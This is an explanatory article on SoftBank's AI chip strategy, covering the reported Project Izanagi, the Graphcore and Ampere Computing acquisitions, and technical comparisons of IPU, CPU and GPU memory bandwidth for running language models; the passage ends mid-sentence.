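# SoftBank's AI chip business: Project Izanagi, Graphcore and Ampere Computing

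## What was Project Izanagi, and what has become of it?

Project Izanagi is the reported code name of a plan by Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, to build an artificial-intelligence chip business that could compete with Nvidia, the American market leader. Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son Seeks to Build a $100 Billion AI Chip Venture* made the plan public in February 2024. SoftBank already controlled Arm, a British company known for the processor designs in smartphones, and then bought two smaller chip designers, Graphcore in 2024 and Ampere Computing in 2025. By December 2026 there was no public record of anyone having shown, manufactured or shipped an Izanagi chip, and the press was using the name for SoftBank's AI chip strategy as a whole.

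Most of the published detail about Izanagi comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg or the Financial Times. SoftBank's own statements cover its purchases, Arm's products and Son's general ambitions. Later articles have repeated a funding scenario from Bloomberg's report as though SoftBank had committed the money.

### What the chips do and who makes them

A central processing unit (CPU) is a general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and ordinary programs. In an AI data centre, it also prepares data and sends work to other chips. An AI accelerator does one kind of work much faster. Neural networks spend most of their computation on matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands at once if its designers give up some of the CPU's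 flexibility. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites a 2018 lecture in which computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson said Google's first accelerator had 29 times a CPU's throughput when running neural networks and 80 times the energy efficiency.

The leading accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to draw images. Peake ranks the American firm AMD second and says that only a handful of other designs, including Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, have been deployed to any real extent.

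AI companies use accelerators for two jobs. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from data. Inference runs the finished model. Harold (2026), in *Europe’s AI chip moment*, sees the market moving from training towards inference, where memory and the movement of data count for more. The reason lies in how a language model writes. It produces text in tokens, pieces of a word or so, one after another, because each token depends on those before it. For every token the chip has to read weights out of its memory. When the model writes for a single user, that reading sets a ceiling:

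**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a second that a chip can read from its memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and the chip reads 3,500 billion bytes a second, it can generate at most 50 tokens a second for one user (3,500 billion ÷ 70 billion), however fast its arithmetic is. A chip with a tenth of the bandwidth could generate at most five. Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip must also read stored results for the earlier text. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so only that part counts in the calculation. A data centre that serves many users together can read the weights once and apply them to everyone's request, so its total output can be far above the single-user figure. If a chip has a small, very fast memory of its own and a slower one outside, the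 relevant bandwidth is that of the memory holding the weights.

Designing such a chip and manufacturing it are separate businesses. When engineers finish a design, they "tape it out", or send it to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. The foundry returns samples, the engineers test them, and volume production starts only if the samples work. Nvidia and AMD rely on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Intel is unusual in designing chips and running its own factories. A company without factories needs foundry capacity as well as a good design before it can sell chips.

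Arm's traditional business stops even earlier in this chain. It owns an instruction set, the set of basic commands that a processor can carry out, and CPU designs that use it. Haas (2026) explains in *Message from Arm CEO* that customers pay an upfront licence fee and then a royalty on every chip that contains an Arm-based CPU. For the quarter from July to September 2026, Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) investor relations material* lists $773 million from licences and $670 million from royalties, with a gross margin of 98%. Such a high margin is possible because Arm's customers pay the foundry to make the chips, whereas a company that sells finished chips has to pay that expense itself.

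Nvidia's position also rests on CUDA, its own system for programming its GPUs, because much AI software depends on it. A buyer who switches to another accelerator has to adapt and retest programs, and may find that some tools are unavailable. In Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank's Intel AI processor plans in doubt*, Anton Shilov calls Graphcore's hardware "rather competitive" and blames its failure to catch on with developers partly on CUDA. Peddie, in *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank*, goes further and describes the cost of switching as prohibitive whatever the merits of the chip. So besides money and a fast chip, Izanagi needed software that developers would accept, or customers large enough to write their own.

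### How SoftBank came to chips

SoftBank bought Arm for $32 billion in 2016 and later tried to sell it to Nvidia, but the sale fell through in 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics. It listed Arm on the stock market in September 2023 and kept about 90% of the shares. Its holding has since fallen slightly, to 86.7% of the votes, according to SoftBank Group's annual report, *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026). Son now wants to challenge Nvidia, and Arm is the main asset he is using to do it.

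SoftBank also held shares in Nvidia until it sold them in October 2025, according to Deep News' *Tech Stock Valuation Surge Drives SoftBank's Profit Surge* (2025). ICTbusiness' *SoftBank Turns to AI After Divesting Nvidia Shares* quotes SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, as saying that the group needed to sell existing holdings to pay for its large investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Some writers have instead treated the sale as a declaration of rivalry with Nvidia.

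Son's stated motive is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he has predicted for years. The term has no agreed definition but usually means AI able to match people across most intellectual work. In October 2023 he complained to Japanese business customers that most experts could neither define AGI nor say when it would arrive. "I'm convinced AGI will be real in 10 years," he said, according to Bloomberg. People with knowledge of the chip project told Bloomberg that he named it after Izanagi, the Japanese god of creation and life, partly because the name contains the letters AGI.

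By 2026 Son was using the term artificial superintelligence (ASI), which *CEO Message* (Son, 2026) describes as AI that will "far surpass human intelligence". He wants SoftBank to become the leading "platform provider" for it. He argues that superintelligence would need models, the models would need enormous computing power, and a group that hopes to lead the field should therefore hold a strong position in semiconductors. This argument doesn't establish which chip SoftBank should build, or whether building one is better than buying Nvidia's. Son also wrote that he had rewritten the life plan he drew up at 19, which had him handing over the business in his sixties, so that he could pursue ASI into his seventies.

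### The $100 billion report

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Son was seeking "as much as" $100 billion for a venture that would complement Arm and supply chips essential for AI. One unnamed source described a scenario under consideration in which SoftBank would put in $30 billion and another $70 billion might come from institutions in the Middle East. The sources said nobody had yet decided how to fund the project or where to spend the money, and that the plan might change. It was unclear which company would develop the technology. SoftBank and Arm declined to comment.

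The same sources said that Son was leading the project and that Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive and a SoftBank director, was advising him. They said the project was separate from the chip ambitions of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with whom Son had discussed raising money for semiconductor manufacturing. One person told Bloomberg that Son had also sought help with the chip venture from the leaders of another AI company in which he hoped to invest, but that they had refused.

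SoftBank could not easily have paid for such a plan alone. It held ¥6.2 trillion, about $41 billion, in cash and equivalents at the end of 2023, so even its own $30 billion share would have taken nearly three-quarters of that. Son had used outside investors' money before in his Vision Fund, a technology investment fund that began in 2017 and also had a $100 billion target and Middle Eastern backers. But Data Center Dynamics puts the fund's loss in the year to March 2023 at $32 billion, which is unlikely to have made a second request easier.

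There is no public sign that any Gulf money reached Izanagi. The last specific news is from August 2024, when the Financial Times reported, according to Tom's Hardware's summary, that Son had approached investors in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but had no concrete agreement. The $100 billion is best read as the most Son was said to be seeking in early 2024, not as a budget, and nobody has shown that SoftBank raised or spent it.

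### Intel, TSMC and a timetable

The August 2024 report also gave the first detailed account of how SoftBank planned to get a chip made. The Financial Times's unnamed sources said the company had been negotiating with Intel. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank held talks with Intel about developing an AI chip* (2024) reports that SoftBank also wanted to develop the accompanying software and help supply electricity to customers' data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel would have manufactured the chips and had also offered its design skills.

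The talks collapsed, and SoftBank blamed Intel, saying it could not meet SoftBank's demands for volume and speed, according to Reuters' *SoftBank scraps AI chips tie-up plan with Intel, FT reports* (2024). This is only SoftBank's side, relayed by anonymous sources, and Intel did not publicly give its own. The talks ended before Intel announced thousands of job cuts that August, so the cuts themselves did not cause the collapse, although Intel may well have been a difficult partner while preparing them.

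SoftBank turned to TSMC, the largest foundry in the world, but had no agreement with it by August 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, an agreement would be hard to get because TSMC was already struggling to meet orders from Nvidia and AMD. A newcomer that wants to take business from Nvidia has to compete with it for capacity at the same factories, usually with a smaller order and no record as a customer.

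Son was meanwhile seeking backing for the idea from Google and Meta. Both had reason to want an alternative to Nvidia, but they would have been helping a company that planned to compete with them in data centres and software. Critics saw a similar problem at Arm, whose customers design data-centre processors and might object if Arm or SoftBank began selling finished chips that competed with theirs. SoftBank was reportedly willing to take that risk.

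Nikkei Asia reported that Arm would set up an AI chip division, with a prototype by spring 2025 and mass production possibly starting that autumn. The Decoder's *Masayoshi Son's $64 billion AI gambit*, a summary of that report, states that Arm would pay the initial development costs of several hundred billion yen, with SoftBank's support. The $64 billion in the title covered robotics and data centres as well as chips, so it is not a revised cost estimate for Izanagi.

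In *SoftBank's Izanagi AI processor could arrive in 2025, says report*, published on 31 December 2024, Clarke relayed a later schedule from Bloomberg's sources, with prototypes in summer 2025 and chips ready to ship in 2026. Bloomberg had also reported that Arm approached Intel about buying its products business in September 2024, a month after news of the failed partnership. Clarke himself guessed that Arm and Graphcore would supply the design skills for Izanagi, which was reasonable given what SoftBank owned at the time.

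### From a chip to a strategy

Summer 2025 passed without a public prototype. On SoftBank Group's results call in February 2026, a questioner asked about research that the group was paying Arm to do on alternative technology for "accelerated compute", or work done on accelerators. The questioner asked whether the chips were for Stargate, the AI data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX, and when more would be known. Jason Child, Arm's finance chief, gave no details. According to SoftBank Group's English record, he said there would be no announcement until a product had taped out, the samples had come back and worked, and customers had placed orders they could not cancel. He applied the same rule to SoftBank, Arm, Graphcore and Ampere, and mentioned shortages of wafers and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside most large accelerators.

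This exchange is the best evidence on the record that accelerator work continued. In SoftBank Group's Japanese transcript, which includes the full question, the questioner treats the paid research as a fact, and Child does not dispute it. Under his rule, SoftBank could have samples in a laboratory and say nothing, which limits what outsiders can conclude from its silence. But when he spoke, two years after Bloomberg's first report, no accelerator from the group had met all his conditions and reached the point of announcement.

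A month later Arm did announce a chip, the Arm AGI CPU, a data-centre CPU that runs systems and feeds accelerators. "AGI" is just part of the product's name, though the same letters appear in "Izanagi". The chip does not take over the work of Nvidia's GPUs, so it cannot count as the Nvidia rival that Bloomberg described in 2024.

In April 2026 the name Izanagi reappeared with a wider meaning. In 2024 it had meant a proposed venture with a possible price, but now it covered SoftBank's AI chip effort generally. Reuters' *Arm CEO Haas in line to lead much of SoftBank's global business* relayed a Financial Times report that a larger role for Haas would push forward "SoftBank's AI chip strategy, Project Izanagi". SoftBank Group's own notice, *SoftBank Announces Expanded Role for Rene Haas; Continues as Arm CEO* (2026), described the task as helping to coordinate its semiconductor and AI companies.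 Under the wider meaning, any sale by Arm or purchase of a chip company could be called progress on Izanagi.

Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* reports that Son named chips as one of four priorities at the June 2026 shareholders' meeting, alongside AI models, infrastructure and robotics. The agenda asked shareholders to add semiconductors, among other fields, to the business purposes in the company's articles, according to The Next Web (2026). SoftBank never made such public commitments to Izanagi. In his written message from the same day, however, Son discussed semiconductors only through Arm and did not mention Izanagi, Graphcore or Ampere.

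His case had shifted too. The 2024 plan was to compete with Nvidia in accelerators, where SoftBank was weak, but by 2026 he was telling shareholders that the competition would move to CPUs, where SoftBank was strong. He argued that GPUs mattered most in the first phase of AI, but that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would make CPUs the cornerstone. Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* quotes him as saying that "the CPU not the GPU will play a more central role". Demand for CPUs may well rise, because agents run a great deal of ordinary software between calls to a model. But the model still needs hardware for its matrix multiplications, and Son has an obvious interest in a forecast that favours the kind of chip Arm has always designed.

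### The supposed Graphcore and Ampere chip

Several articles nevertheless describe an Izanagi chip as a definite product. Peddie, whose firm tracks AI processors, writes that Graphcore and Ampere are developing it together. He says it combines Graphcore's accelerator, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), with Ampere's Arm-based CPU design, and that SoftBank aims to install it in Stargate data centres in 2026. He gives no source for these claims, though he leaves open whether the chip would carry Graphcore's name.

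The claim that Izanagi chips will go into Stargate in 2026 appeared earlier, in December 2025, in Mammoth Times' *SoftBank’s AI Vertical Play*, a syndicated article from TokenRing AI, a company that sells AI software tools. That article bases the claim on what "the industry expects". Both articles also call Arm, Ampere and Graphcore the "Silicon Trinity" and say that SoftBank is merging Graphcore's programming software with Ampere's open-source tools. Peddie's article therefore seems to repeat TokenRing's or draw on the same unknown source, so it does little to confirm the claim. TokenRing is also careless with details that can be checked. It calls Izanagi "a $100 billion venture", stating Bloomberg's upper figure as fact, and cites unpublished SoftBank tests as evidence of a 30% cost saving.

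The companies' own statements do not support the story. Child declined to say whether the group's accelerator research was meant for Stargate. In the same month SoftBank Corp. (2026), the group's Japanese telecoms company, announced a joint project with Ampere to run small AI models more efficiently on Ampere's CPUs, but it involved no new chip. SoftBank's 2026 annual report lists the two companies separately, describing Ampere as a designer of CPUs and Graphcore as a developer of AI chips. Graphcore's co-founder, Nigel Toon, left in July 2026. In his farewell post, *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (Toon, 2026), he praised the company's growth under SoftBank but did not mention Izanagi, Ampere or Stargate. The page also carried an advertisement for engineers to build Graphcore's next generation of silicon.

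The joint chip is plausible but unconfirmed. The two chip designers have the same owner and good reason to work together, and a secret project would also leave little public evidence. The 2026 date is easier to judge. With less than a month of the year left, there was no public sign of an Izanagi chip in any Stargate data centre.

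## What did SoftBank get when it bought Graphcore?

Graphcore gave SoftBank a finished AI accelerator for data centres, with the software to program it. Arm had never sold such a product. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Bristol in 2016 and shipped their first chip to Microsoft two years later. The design was fast and unusual, but few customers bought it. When SoftBank took over in July 2024, Graphcore had lost hundreds of millions of dollars and its newest chip was more than two years old. It has not announced a new chip since.

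### How the chip works

Graphcore's IPU is in effect a large number of small computers on one piece of silicon. The latest version has 1,472 "tiles", each with a processor core and its own memory. According to Graphcore's *IPU hardware overview*, a core can directly read and write only the memory on its own tile, which has to hold the tile's code as well as its data. Each core switches among six programs, so the chip can have 8,832 in progress at once.

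A GPU has thousands of simpler cores, which work in groups. All the cores in a group carry out the same instruction at once on different numbers. *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (Jia, Tillman and colleagues, 2019) explains that this suits large, regular blocks of data, but that a GPU slows down when the cores in a group need to do different things or read from scattered addresses. An IPU core avoids this slowdown because it runs its own program from its own memory. That helps with irregular data, such as the graphs that chemists use to represent molecules. Most of a language model's running time, though, goes to large, dense matrix multiplications, which GPUs already do well.

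A tile can't read its neighbours' memory, so the tiles need a way to share results. Graphcore uses a method from the 1980s called bulk synchronous parallel execution. Each tile computes with the data it already holds, then waits until all the others have finished. The tiles then exchange data over a network on the chip, and the next round begins. No tile can change a number while another is reading it, which removes a common source of errors in parallel programs. However, each round takes as long as its slowest tile.

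Graphcore wrote software called Poplar to divide a neural network among 1,472 tiles, which would be impractical to do by hand. A programmer describes the calculation as a graph whose nodes are small pieces of code and whose connections show what data each piece needs. Poplar's compiler then assigns code and data to tiles and schedules the exchanges between them. Graphcore also connected Poplar to PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used AI programming frameworks, so developers could keep using familiar tools.

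The latest chip, Bow, came out in March 2022. It is made of two silicon wafers bonded together, and *The WoW Factor* (Toon and Knowles, 2022) presented it as the world's first processor to use the technique. One wafer carries the tiles and matches the previous IPU, the GC200. The other helps deliver power and adds no memory. SemiAnalysis' *Graphcore Announces World’s First 3D Wafer On Wafer Hybrid Bond Processor* describes the processor as practically unchanged, except that its clock runs at 1.85 GHz instead of 1.325 GHz. That 40% increase in clock speed accounts for Graphcore's advertised performance gain of "up to 40%".

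### Fast memory, but very little of it

The main attraction of the IPU is the speed of its memory. The tiles use static RAM (SRAM), which sits on the chip beside the cores. It is much faster than the dynamic RAM (DRAM) in which GPUs keep a model's weights, but takes up far more space per byte. Graphcore's *Bow IPU Processor* lists 900 MB of memory on each chip, with a bandwidth of 65.4 terabytes a second. Graphcore's slides for a workshop at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2024) give 2 terabytes a second for the main memory of the A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020.

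Jia and colleagues, who worked at the investment firm Citadel, tested how much of the advertised bandwidth a program could use. Citadel paid for the work, though Graphcore provided the test system and reviewed the manuscript. The chip was the first IPU, which had 1,216 tiles, 304 MiB of memory and a nominal bandwidth of 45 TB/s. Their best program read 30.7 TB/s, which was 98.6% of the limit they had calculated for reading alone, so the nominal figure appears to add reading and writing together. They had to write it in assembly language, the processor's own basic instructions, to reach that speed. A simple loop written for Poplar reached 7.6 TB/s.

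In the same study, the IPU clearly beat Nvidia's V100 GPU at matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic. Neither chip was clearly better in mixed precision, which multiplies 16-bit numbers and is more common in AI.

The price of the fast memory is capacity. Take again the model with 70 billion one-byte weights, or 70 GB in all:

**70 GB ÷ 0.9 GB per chip ≈ 78 chips**

In practice it would take more, because the tiles also have to store their programs and intermediate results. Graphcore's 64-chip system, the Bow Pod64, has only 57.6 GB of memory on its chips, and the next larger system that Toon and Knowles describe has 256 chips. A single A100 with 80 GB of memory could hold the same weights, but with little room for anything else.

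A customer who did put 78 IPUs together would have a very fast machine. If each chip holds a different part of the model and each token passes through them in turn, the bandwidth rule gives a ceiling of about 930 tokens a second for one user (65.4 TB/s ÷ 70 GB). If only two-thirds of the bandwidth is available for reading, as on the first IPU, the ceiling is about 620. Even that is more than twenty times the A100's ceiling of 29, though the buyer has to pay for dozens of chips to get it. These theoretical limits ignore the time that chips spend waiting and passing results to each other.

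The cheaper option is to keep the weights outside the chip. Graphcore's four-chip machines come with up to 260 GB of memory, nearly all of it external DRAM, so one machine could store the whole model. But the tiles cannot read that memory directly, so the program has to copy the weights onto the chips between rounds of computing. The slower external memory then limits how fast the model can run.

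Limited on-chip memory mattered less when Graphcore started. Jia and colleagues wrote in 2019 that 304 MiB was typically enough for many of the models then in use. The GC200 roughly tripled the memory, but Bow added none, and by 2022 the largest language models needed many times more memory than a single chip had. Toon and Knowles advertised Bow using EfficientNet, a compact image-recognition model. They claimed more than five times the performance of a comparable A100 system at half the price, but a result on such a small model is weak evidence of how the chip would handle a large one.

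Peddie's figures for Bow are much lower, at 47.5 MB of on-chip memory and 7.5 TB/s of bandwidth. He also writes that the second wafer increased memory density. Graphcore's documents contradict him on all three points. The tile count supports Graphcore's memory capacity, since 1,472 tiles with 624 KB each come to just under 900 MB. Jia and colleagues measured about four times Peddie's bandwidth figure on an older chip. His 47.5 may be a bandwidth in TB/s mislabeled as MB, because Bow's 40% improvement implies that the GC200's memory ran at about 47 TB/s.

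### Why so few customers bought it

Investors put nearly $700 million into Graphcore and valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020, according to Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024). Its sales were far too low to justify that valuation. XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* puts revenue at $10 million in 2019 and lower in the years that followed. In 2022 revenue fell 46% to $2.7 million, and the company lost about $204 million before tax, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore*.

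Outlook Business' *SoftBank Acquires AI ChipMaker Graphcore for Undisclosed Amount* reports that Graphcore cut its staff from 631 to 494 in 2022 and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea. Toon had predicted in 2019 that revenue would reach $1 billion in 2024. It was $4 million in 2023, according to a Sifted article reposted by BeBeez, and late that year Graphcore warned of material uncertainty about its ability to stay in business.

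Toon blamed a shortage of capital, telling reporters that Graphcore's funding was "tiny when compared to other major players in the space" and that its 500 people had been competing with companies that had tens of thousands working on the problem. He has a point, because a chip company has to pay for new designs and software long before it can sell anything. In November 2026 Fractile, a British start-up whose first commercial chips are due in 2027, raised $720 million in a single round, Harold reports. That is more than Graphcore raised in total as an independent company. But a lack of money doesn't explain why customers bought so few of the chips Graphcore had already built.

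Graphcore also blamed the wider economy for weak demand, according to Morningstar's *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*. The economy might help to explain weak demand in 2022, but not in 2023, when demand for Nvidia's chips soared and Graphcore still sold almost nothing.

Losing customers hurt Graphcore. A 2019 deal to supply Microsoft fell through in 2022. In 2023 Graphcore pulled out of China because of American export controls, and many of its customers were thought to be Chinese, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). But revenue had already collapsed by then, so leaving China made things worse but was probably not the main cause of its decline.

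Former employees told Sifted that Graphcore had made poor commercial and technical decisions, and that the AI market had moved in the wrong direction for the company. The memory problem fits that account. As language models grew, buyers needed dozens of IPUs just to hold a large one. They also had to move their programs from Nvidia's CUDA to Poplar. These two obstacles probably best explain the weak sales, because they affected almost any company that wanted to run large models. More capital might have paid for better software and a chip with more memory, so Toon's explanation is partly compatible with this one.

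### What SoftBank paid

Toon (2024) announced the sale on 11 July 2024 in *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute*, without giving a price. AnandTech's *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (2024) cites EE Times for a price of $400 million and the BBC for $500 million. Data Center Dynamics cites a Financial Times report that put the price at $600 million, based on unnamed sources. Toon said the $500 million figure was inaccurate but did not give another.

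Most reports put the price between $500 million and $600 million, about a fifth of Graphcore's peak valuation. Sifted's sources said this was less than investors had put in. Only investors with preference shares, which are paid out first, would therefore get any money back. Toon confirmed that employees with ordinary shares would get nothing, although he would receive a payout himself.

### New money and more staff

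Toon promised at the time of the sale that Graphcore would significantly expand its British workforce, but at first the company kept shrinking. Endole's *Graphcore Limited*, a summary of the company's filed accounts, lists 342 employees for the 15 months to March 2025, 91 fewer than in the previous accounts. Turnover rose from about £3 million to £70.8 million, although Graphcore had no new chip to sell. The most likely source of the increase is SoftBank paying for development work, as it does at Arm, but this is an inference.

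Graphcore received much larger sums in 2026. CompTrack's *Graphcore Limited*, which compiles data from the British company register, lists share issues worth $55.2 million in February and $10.4 million in March. On 10 April Graphcore issued a single share for $457 million. A company spokesperson confirmed that the money came from SoftBank, according to a CNBC report relayed by Digital Today. SoftBank already owned the whole company, so the number of shares made no practical difference. The three issues total about $523 million, close to what SoftBank reportedly paid for Graphcore. An unnamed person familiar with both companies told CNBC that the April payment was only part of the funding due that year.

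Some of this money has evidently gone into hiring. By the end of July 2026 Graphcore had almost 1,000 employees, according to Toon, nearly three times the number in its accounts to March 2025. It had opened development centres in Austin, Texas, and Bengaluru, India, and was about to move into a new headquarters in Bristol. Peddie reports that SoftBank has committed £1 billion to the Bengaluru campus, which is to have 500 semiconductor engineering jobs. Toon confirms that the centre exists but gives no sum, and the £1 billion is best read as planned rather than completed spending.

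### What Graphcore is designing now

Graphcore is recruiting people to design new AI chips, but it has not publicly named or described one. Graphcore's *SoC Architect* (2026), a job notice from March 2026, sought engineers to work on "upcoming AI acceleration platforms". An SoC, or system on a chip, combines several kinds of component on a single chip. The notice also describes Graphcore as "delivering key technology into the fast-growing SoftBank AI ecosystem", so the company now presents itself as a supplier to SoftBank's other businesses.

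Graphcore's *Graduate SoC Architect* (2026), a job notice from May, lists "silicon bring-up", or getting the first samples of a chip to run, among the duties. Graphcore evidently expects to have samples eventually, but the notice gives no date. Graphcore's *SoC Architect*, a version of the March vacancy on another job site, refers to several silicon projects running in parallel, so the company may be developing more than one chip.

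It isn't clear that any of them will be an IPU. The March and May notices refer only to AI acceleration, not to the IPU. They list experience with external DDR memory, PCIe and Ethernet as useful, but Bow systems already use all three, so this is little evidence of what the new design will be. The founders who conceived the IPU have also left. Knowles resigned as a director in August 2025, Toon left eleven months later, and Marcus McElroy now runs the company. His engineers could keep the IPU's tiles and add a large external memory that the tiles can read directly, or they could start again with a more conventional accelerator.

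In June 2026 Peddie still described Bow as Graphcore's most recent commercial chip, and there was no public sign of a successor by December.

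## What did SoftBank get when it bought Ampere Computing?

Ampere Computing designs CPUs for data-centre servers. Renée James, a former president of Intel, founded the company in California in 2017, and all its processors use Arm's instruction set. SoftBank bought it in 2025 for $6.5 billion, more than ten times the reported price of Graphcore. It got working products and about 1,000 engineers, but very few sales. Ampere does not sell a substitute for Nvidia's GPUs.

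### Many small cores

A modern CPU contains several cores, each of which can run its own program. Ampere's Altra chips have up to 80 cores and its Altra Max chips have up to 128. Arm designed the cores in both. For its next family, AmpereOne, Ampere designed the cores itself and kept only Arm's instruction set. AmpereOne came out in 2023 with up to 192 cores, the most in the industry at the time according to TechRadar's *Breaking the 1000-core barrier*. Ampere rated the family at 200 to 350 watts at launch, which is less than two watts per core for the 192-core chip.

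Many small cores suit cloud companies, which rent out each server to several customers at once. Much of the work consists of small, separate requests to websites and databases, and extra cores usually help more with these than a faster core would. Ampere's cores are also single-threaded, meaning each runs one stream of instructions at a time. Many Intel and AMD server cores run two, which keeps more of the core busy. But the two streams share the same circuits, so one customer's program can slow down another's.

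One drawback is that a program that cannot be split across cores runs more slowly on a small core. Another is that customers need versions of their software for Arm instead of x86, the instruction set that Intel's and AMD's chips use. Ampere also lost its lead in core counts in 2024, when AMD released its Turin processors, which also have up to 192 cores.

Tom's Hardware's *Ampere unveils monstrous 512-core AmpereOne Aurora processor* describes two larger chips that Ampere planned, the 256-core AmpereOne MX and the 512-core Aurora. Ampere announced Aurora in July 2024. It would be partly an accelerator, with circuits for AI arithmetic and support for high-bandwidth memory. Ampere called it a "future product" and promised that it could handle some training as well as inference.

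The schedule seems to have slipped. GIXtools' *Ampere unveils 512-core AmpereOne Aurora chip with integrated AI acceleration* listed MX for 2025 and Aurora for 2026 at the earliest. When SoftBank completed the purchase in November 2025, Converge Digest still listed 192 cores as the maximum in Ampere's range. By December 2026 there was no public sign that Aurora had shipped.

### Why these CPUs cannot replace GPUs

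A CPU can run a language model, but its memory is too slow to run a large one well. AmpereOne chips with eight channels of DDR5-5200, a common type of server memory, show the difficulty. Each channel moves 8 bytes at a time, 5.2 billion times a second, so the eight together provide about 333 GB/s. Take a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights of one byte each. By the bandwidth rule, the most the chip can write for one user is:

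**333 GB/s ÷ 8 GB per token ≈ 41.6 tokens per second**

That is faster than most people read, so one person chatting with the model might not notice the limit. On a model with 70 billion weights, the limit falls to fewer than five tokens a second.

Nvidia's A100, the 2020 GPU with 2 TB/s of bandwidth, has a ceiling of 250 tokens a second on the smaller model. The B200, from Nvidia's more recent Blackwell generation, reads about 8 TB/s, which raises the ceiling to 1,000, or 24 times that of the Ampere chip. The CPU compares even less well when many users share each reading of the weights, because arithmetic speed then matters more. The same happens when a model reads a long prompt, because it can process all the words together.

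### Where CPUs do serve AI

CPUs do better when they have to read less data for each token. Storing each weight in half a byte, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, doubles the ceiling in the example to about 83 tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the reading by using only some of their weights for each token. With a model that has 30 billion one-byte weights but uses 3 billion at a time, the same CPU can generate up to 111 tokens a second. The server still has to store all 30 billion weights, but servers have plenty of memory.

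SoftBank Corp., the group's telecoms company, tested small language models and mixture-of-experts models in a joint project with Ampere that it announced in February 2026. The two companies used some servers with only CPUs and others that also had GPUs. Orchestrator, a program that SoftBank Corp. is developing, controlled where each model ran. On the Ampere chips, the companies used a version of llama.cpp, a free program for running language models, that Ampere had adapted to its processors.

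The companies reported that the CPUs could handle more inference jobs at once, on less power, than "typical GPU-based configurations". They also reported that models loaded much faster, which is useful if an AI agent keeps switching between several small ones. But they gave no figures in the announcement and did not identify the GPUs, and both companies belong to SoftBank. The result is believable for small models, since a large GPU wastes power when it is underused. It is not evidence that Ampere's chips could run the large models for which companies buy most of Nvidia's GPUs.

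AI agents also create ordinary work for CPUs, the demand Son has in mind when he predicts a larger role for CPUs. An agent that writes software may search files, query a database and test its code dozens of times in one task, so a company running thousands of agents needs many CPU cores.

Accelerators also need CPUs to work alongside them. *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in which SoftBank is a major investor, pairs its own accelerator, Jalapeño, with AMD's Turin CPUs. Robert Ho, a hardware vice-president at OpenAI, called the choice "pragmatic" and said Nvidia's rival CPU, Vera, was a little less mature as a stand-alone product. So there is a market here for Ampere, but its connection to OpenAI through SoftBank was evidently not enough to win this part of it.

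### The purchase

SoftBank signed the agreement to buy Ampere on 19 March 2025, US time. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025) gives the price as $6.5 billion for the whole company and says SoftBank expected to borrow the money from Mizuho Bank and other lenders. The private equity firm Carlyle held 59.65% of the votes and the software and cloud company Oracle held 32.27%. Arm held the other 8.08%, so SoftBank already had an indirect stake in Ampere.

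SoftBank Group and Ampere jointly announced an all-cash deal and connected it with SoftBank's spending on AI infrastructure, including Stargate. Ampere would keep its name and its Santa Clara headquarters. Son said Ampere's expertise would help provide the "breakthrough computing power" that artificial superintelligence required, but neither company announced a new chip.

The deal needed approval from American regulators. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had opened an in-depth investigation. SoftBank already controlled Arm, which licenses its technology to both Ampere and Ampere's competitors, so the deal raised the question of whether SoftBank would treat them equally. Sisco (2025) reported in *SoftBank’s $6.5 Billion Deal for Chip Firm Ampere Wins FTC Nod* that the FTC ended its review early, in a decision dated 12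 November. SoftBank completed the purchase on 25 November, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025).

SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) records a cash payment to outsiders of ¥970.7 billion, about $6.2 billion at that day's exchange rate. The other $0.3 billion of the price was the stake that the group already held. SoftBank also spent ¥15.5 billion, or about $99 million, on deal costs.

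### Was Ampere worth $6.5 billion?

Ampere's sales cannot justify the price. The notice from SoftBank Group includes three years of results:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $151.8 million | $46.7 million | $16.5 million |
| Operating loss | $518.3 million | $714.7 million | $510.6 million |
| Net loss | $513.8 million | $830.8 million | $580.8 million |

Ampere's revenue fell by 89% from 2022 to 2024, and SoftBank paid about 395 times the 2024 figure. AmpereOne, the chip family with Ampere's own cores, came out in the middle of this period, but revenue kept falling. Tom's Hardware gives a list price of $5,555 for the 192-core flagship. Even if all of Ampere's 2024 revenue had come from that chip at full price, it would have sold fewer than 3,000. Ampere lost more than $1.9 billion over the three years, and at the end of 2024 its liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.5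 billion.

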